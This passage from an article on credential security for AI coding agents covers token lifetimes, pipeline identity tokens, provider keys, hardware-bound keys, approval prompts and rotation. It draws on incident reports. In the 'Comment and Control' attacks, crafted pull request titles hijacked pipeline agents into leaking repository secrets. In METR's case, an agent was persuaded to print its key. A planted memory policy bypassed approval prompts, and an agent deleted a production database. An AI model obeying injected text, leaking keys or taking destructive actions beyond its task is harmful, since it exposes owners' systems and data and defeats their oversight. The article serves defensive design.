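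*AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, a Help Net Security article sponsored by GitGuardian, gives more detail on the case in which data theft began five minutes after the search started. The agent logged in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, but its first requests to the victim's store of keys and passwords failed because they used the wrong version of the interface. It succeeded with the right version about 28 seconds later.

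Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) cautions that this was one observed case, not an average. Reports also differ on which software was used, though that matters less here than the speed. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed the case to agentic tools in general, while Help Net Security names ARTEX.

The five minutes run from the start of the search, not from the moment the secret leaked. Let L be a token's lifetime, d the delay between its creation and the start of the attack, and s the time the attacker needs to begin taking data. The time left for the theft is

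max(0, L − d − s)

With a one-hour token and the five minutes from Microsoft's case, in minutes:

| How the attacker gets the token | d | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Malware copies it from a running program after one minute | 1 | 54 |
| It appears in a public commit, and a search begins after half an hour | 30 | 25 |
| The search begins a day later | 1,440 | 0 |

A short lifetime therefore protects well against old copies in commits, logs and backups, but poorly against malware on the agent's machine. Most of the secrets GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked four years later, so expiry would remove a large supply of usable keys. To stop a live attack at the speed Microsoft saw, a token would have to expire in less than five minutes, and even then the attacker might take the next one.

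TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* describes a case where expiring credentials would probably have helped. Attackers used secrets stolen from Microsoft's GitHub workflows to publish malicious packages in mid-May 2026. Microsoft apparently never replaced the secrets, and about a month later the same attackers used them to plant malware in 73 of its repositories, according to the security company Cloudsmith and the analysis site OpenSourceMalware. Microsoft confirmed that it had removed some repositories while it investigated, but TechRadar doesn't quote it on the cause.

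An expiry time can also be misleading if the token can be used to obtain something that lasts longer. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), the attackers in Microsoft's report took storage keys and keys for AI services, which could outlast the login that exposed them. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖* describes an intrusion from Microsoft's later analysis in which the attackers added their own credentials to an application and gave it the Global Administrator role. They gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the victim.

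A token's real lifetime is therefore at least as long as that of any credential it can read or create. A developer who has time to remove only a few permissions should start with the ones for creating keys, adding users and reading secret stores. In the example, pushing a branch and deploying to a test server require none of these permissions.

Hourly tokens also need a program to issue them, and that program holds a more powerful credential. If the program runs under the agent's account and keeps this credential in a readable file, a thief can steal the more powerful credential instead of an hourly token.

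### Tokens that a build pipeline issues

When an agent runs in a build pipeline, some credentials come from the pipeline. GitHub gives each job a token for tasks such as downloading the repository, and the token stops working soon after the job ends. A job may also be able to request an identity token, which is a signed statement of the repository and workflow it belongs to. The job sends this token to a cloud provider, which checks it and returns temporary credentials. The project then has no long-lived cloud key to store or leak, but any code that can make the same request can get the same credentials.

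Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that on 17 November an attacker published two malicious versions of a Microsoft package for building agents. They added a file that Python reads whenever it starts, so the malware ran even if nobody used the framework. The malware copied variables and credential files, and read the environments of up to 300 other running processes. It also requested new identity tokens from Microsoft's cloud and from build systems.

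StepSecurity, one of the companies that caught the malware, found code that attempted these requests but no confirmation that any succeeded. The method is still a problem for stripping, because the stolen token doesn't have to exist when the job starts, and removing every stored secret from the environment leaves the ability to request a new one. Eric Paulsen of Coder, which sells development environments, describes a build system with that ability as "itself a credential".

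Even if a harness starts commands without the key in their environment, malicious code running under the same account may still be able to read the key from the harness's own environment. A sandbox that hides other processes prevents this.

An agent in a pipeline can leak secrets without any malware. Ganesan describes attacks from 2026, called Comment and Control, in which attackers used a crafted pull request title to take over several coding agents in pipelines. The agents leaked the repositories' secrets through the code host, so a network rule that allowed connections to the host wouldn't have stopped the leaks. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) reports that Claude Code's GitHub Action could expose workflow secrets when it processed untrusted content from GitHub.

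The job token has to stay, but the agent's job doesn't need every permission the pipeline can grant. In the example, the agent could work in a job that can write to one branch and can't request cloud credentials. A separate job without an agent could then deploy the branch to the test server. That job should install only packages that someone has already checked, since a malicious package there could request the cloud credentials directly. Paulsen also recommends deleting the build environment after each job and blocking connections to unapproved hosts.

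### The key that connects an agent to its provider

A harness needs the key to its hosted model, and the METR theft shows how valuable such a key can be to an attacker. Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon's cloud business found that the largest ARTEX campaign it observed stole keys for AI models and used them to fund the search for more keys.

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* describes how this authority is split between two keys when developers run agents in their own sandboxes. The developer's application keeps the first key outside the sandbox, and that key can manage agent sessions and pay for model use. A program inside the sandbox, called the executor, gets an environment key that can only connect the sandbox to OpenAI's service.

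OpenAI says that code written by the agent can read the environment key. The design doesn't prevent this, but it limits what someone could do with a stolen key. If an attacker persuaded the agent to print its key, as METR's attacker did, they couldn't use it to buy computing time on the developer's account. They might still be able to connect a machine of their own, so the developer should revoke the key after a leak.

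This is a good approach for other credentials that have to stay within an agent's reach. It works because the provider can issue one key for connecting a sandbox and another for paying for a model. A laptop harness that calls a model directly can't separate the two, because its key has to permit model use. A spending limit on that key would still cap the loss, even if nobody notices the theft.

### Keys that never leave the hardware

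A key that can't be copied would avoid the problem of theft altogether. Ganesan's proposed Agent Authenticator keeps each agent's keys in a computer's security chip or other protected hardware. It would handle the example like this:

1. The authenticator, a program outside the agent's account, creates a key that works only with the code host.
2. The developer uses a passkey to sign a mandate, which lists the services and actions the agent may use, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry time.
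3. When the agent wants to push, the harness takes the service's address from the live connection, so the model can't name a false one.
4. The authenticator checks the mandate and signs the request inside the hardware.
5. The code host verifies the signature and the mandate, then issues a short-lived access token that works only together with the agent's key.

Malware that copied every file on the machine still could not log in from another one. If the agent passes part of its work to a second agent, the second agent's mandate must be a subset of the first's, so delegation cannot add authority.

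Ganesan accepts that text planted by an attacker could still lead the agent to misuse any service the mandate permits. The hardware would sign a push of harmful code to `fix-login` just as it would sign a push of good code. This is the confused deputy problem again, and only the mandate's limits reduce it. Ganesan therefore rates the GitHub case as "contained" under the design, not blocked. The agent couldn't publish code from repositories outside its mandate, but repositories inside it would remain at risk.

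Ganesan rates the Nx theft as blocked because no credentials would be on disk to collect. That seems optimistic. The Nx script ran under the user's account and took the user's own GitHub login, so giving the agent a hardware key would help only if the user also stopped keeping ordinary tokens on disk. A database password in a `.env` file would also remain, unless the database accepted another form of login.

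Code running under the same account could also request a signature from the authenticator. The authenticator would reject requests from programs it hadn't started, but this check is ordinary software that someone with administrator access could defeat. These ratings are all Ganesan's own judgements, not test results.

### Human approval and its limits

A person who reads each request can catch misuse that a token's permissions allow. Goel rates human approval as highly secure for sensitive operations but slow and prone to fatigue. Cybernews links the secrets in Claude Code's saved approvals to the same fatigue. Microsoft reports that in its simulated attacks, approval prompts were ignored, or a policy planted in an agent's memory bypassed them.

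The usual answer is to ask for approval less often. If the agent in the example pushes and tests 20 times a day and releases to production once a week, approving every push means about 100 prompts in a working week. Approving only releases means one, which the developer is far more likely to read. Ganesan's design works this way. It sends a summary of a single action to the approver's own device, and the approval is valid only for that action. It is still unknown whether people would read even these prompts carefully, and Ganesan leaves that question to user studies.

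Using fewer approval prompts also means that someone has to predict which actions are dangerous. PocketOS might not have listed domain management as dangerous, but the token for it could also delete the database. The list should therefore be based on everything the credential permits, even if its owner created it for a narrower purpose.

Undo is a useful alternative to approval prompts because it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention at the right moment. Before the PocketOS deletion, Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to reverse a volume deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API and also delays the deletion of backups. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, which would stop the deletion earlier but add another prompt. For deletions, the delay is probably more dependable than the confirmation.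 Neither a delay nor a backup can reverse a leak of private code or the theft of customer records, so approval is more useful for actions that send data out.

### Rotation and the cost of narrow tokens

Rotation means replacing a credential and revoking the old one. It limits how long an unnoticed copy stays useful, and it is essential after a known leak. But it can take time to do safely. In the Help Net Security article, GitGuardian advises first finding out which applications depend on the credential, so that replacing it doesn't cause an outage. Afterwards, the owner should check the logs for new keys, accounts and role assignments that an intruder may have created. Doing all this by hand takes more than five minutes.

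Rotating a credential also doesn't cancel other credentials already issued with it. StepSecurity warned users of the malicious Microsoft package that replacing stored secrets wouldn't cancel identity tokens already issued, and told them to review which identities and roles their build systems could use. Scattered copies make rotation harder because every program that reads an old copy will fail until someone updates that copy, whereas with a broker the owner replaces the token once.

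Microsoft recommends managed identities where services support them, according to Infobae. The cloud platform supplies an application's credentials, so developers have no secret to store or rotate. But the November malware tried to use managed identities too. They remove the long-lived copy of the credential but leave the application's permissions unchanged, so the owner still has to restrict those permissions.

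The main practical objection to narrow tokens is that restricting permissions takes time. Goel notes that narrow tokens require a system for managing them and can complicate work when their scope is too small. In the example, the developer can create a personal token once and use it for months. With narrow tokens, the developer needs a new one every hour, a different one for each repository, and a change in permissions whenever the agent's task grows. If the agent fails halfway through a deployment because of a missing permission, a tired developer may replace the narrow token with a broad one and never change it back.

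Services can reduce this effort by making narrow access easy to grant. Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest way to create a token on Railway gave it more access than the work required. With Railway's MCP server, the user logs in through a browser and picks the workspaces and projects that the agent may reach, and the server uses short-lived tokens that it doesn't leave on disk. That takes little more effort than creating an account-wide token. But Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, since an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong database.
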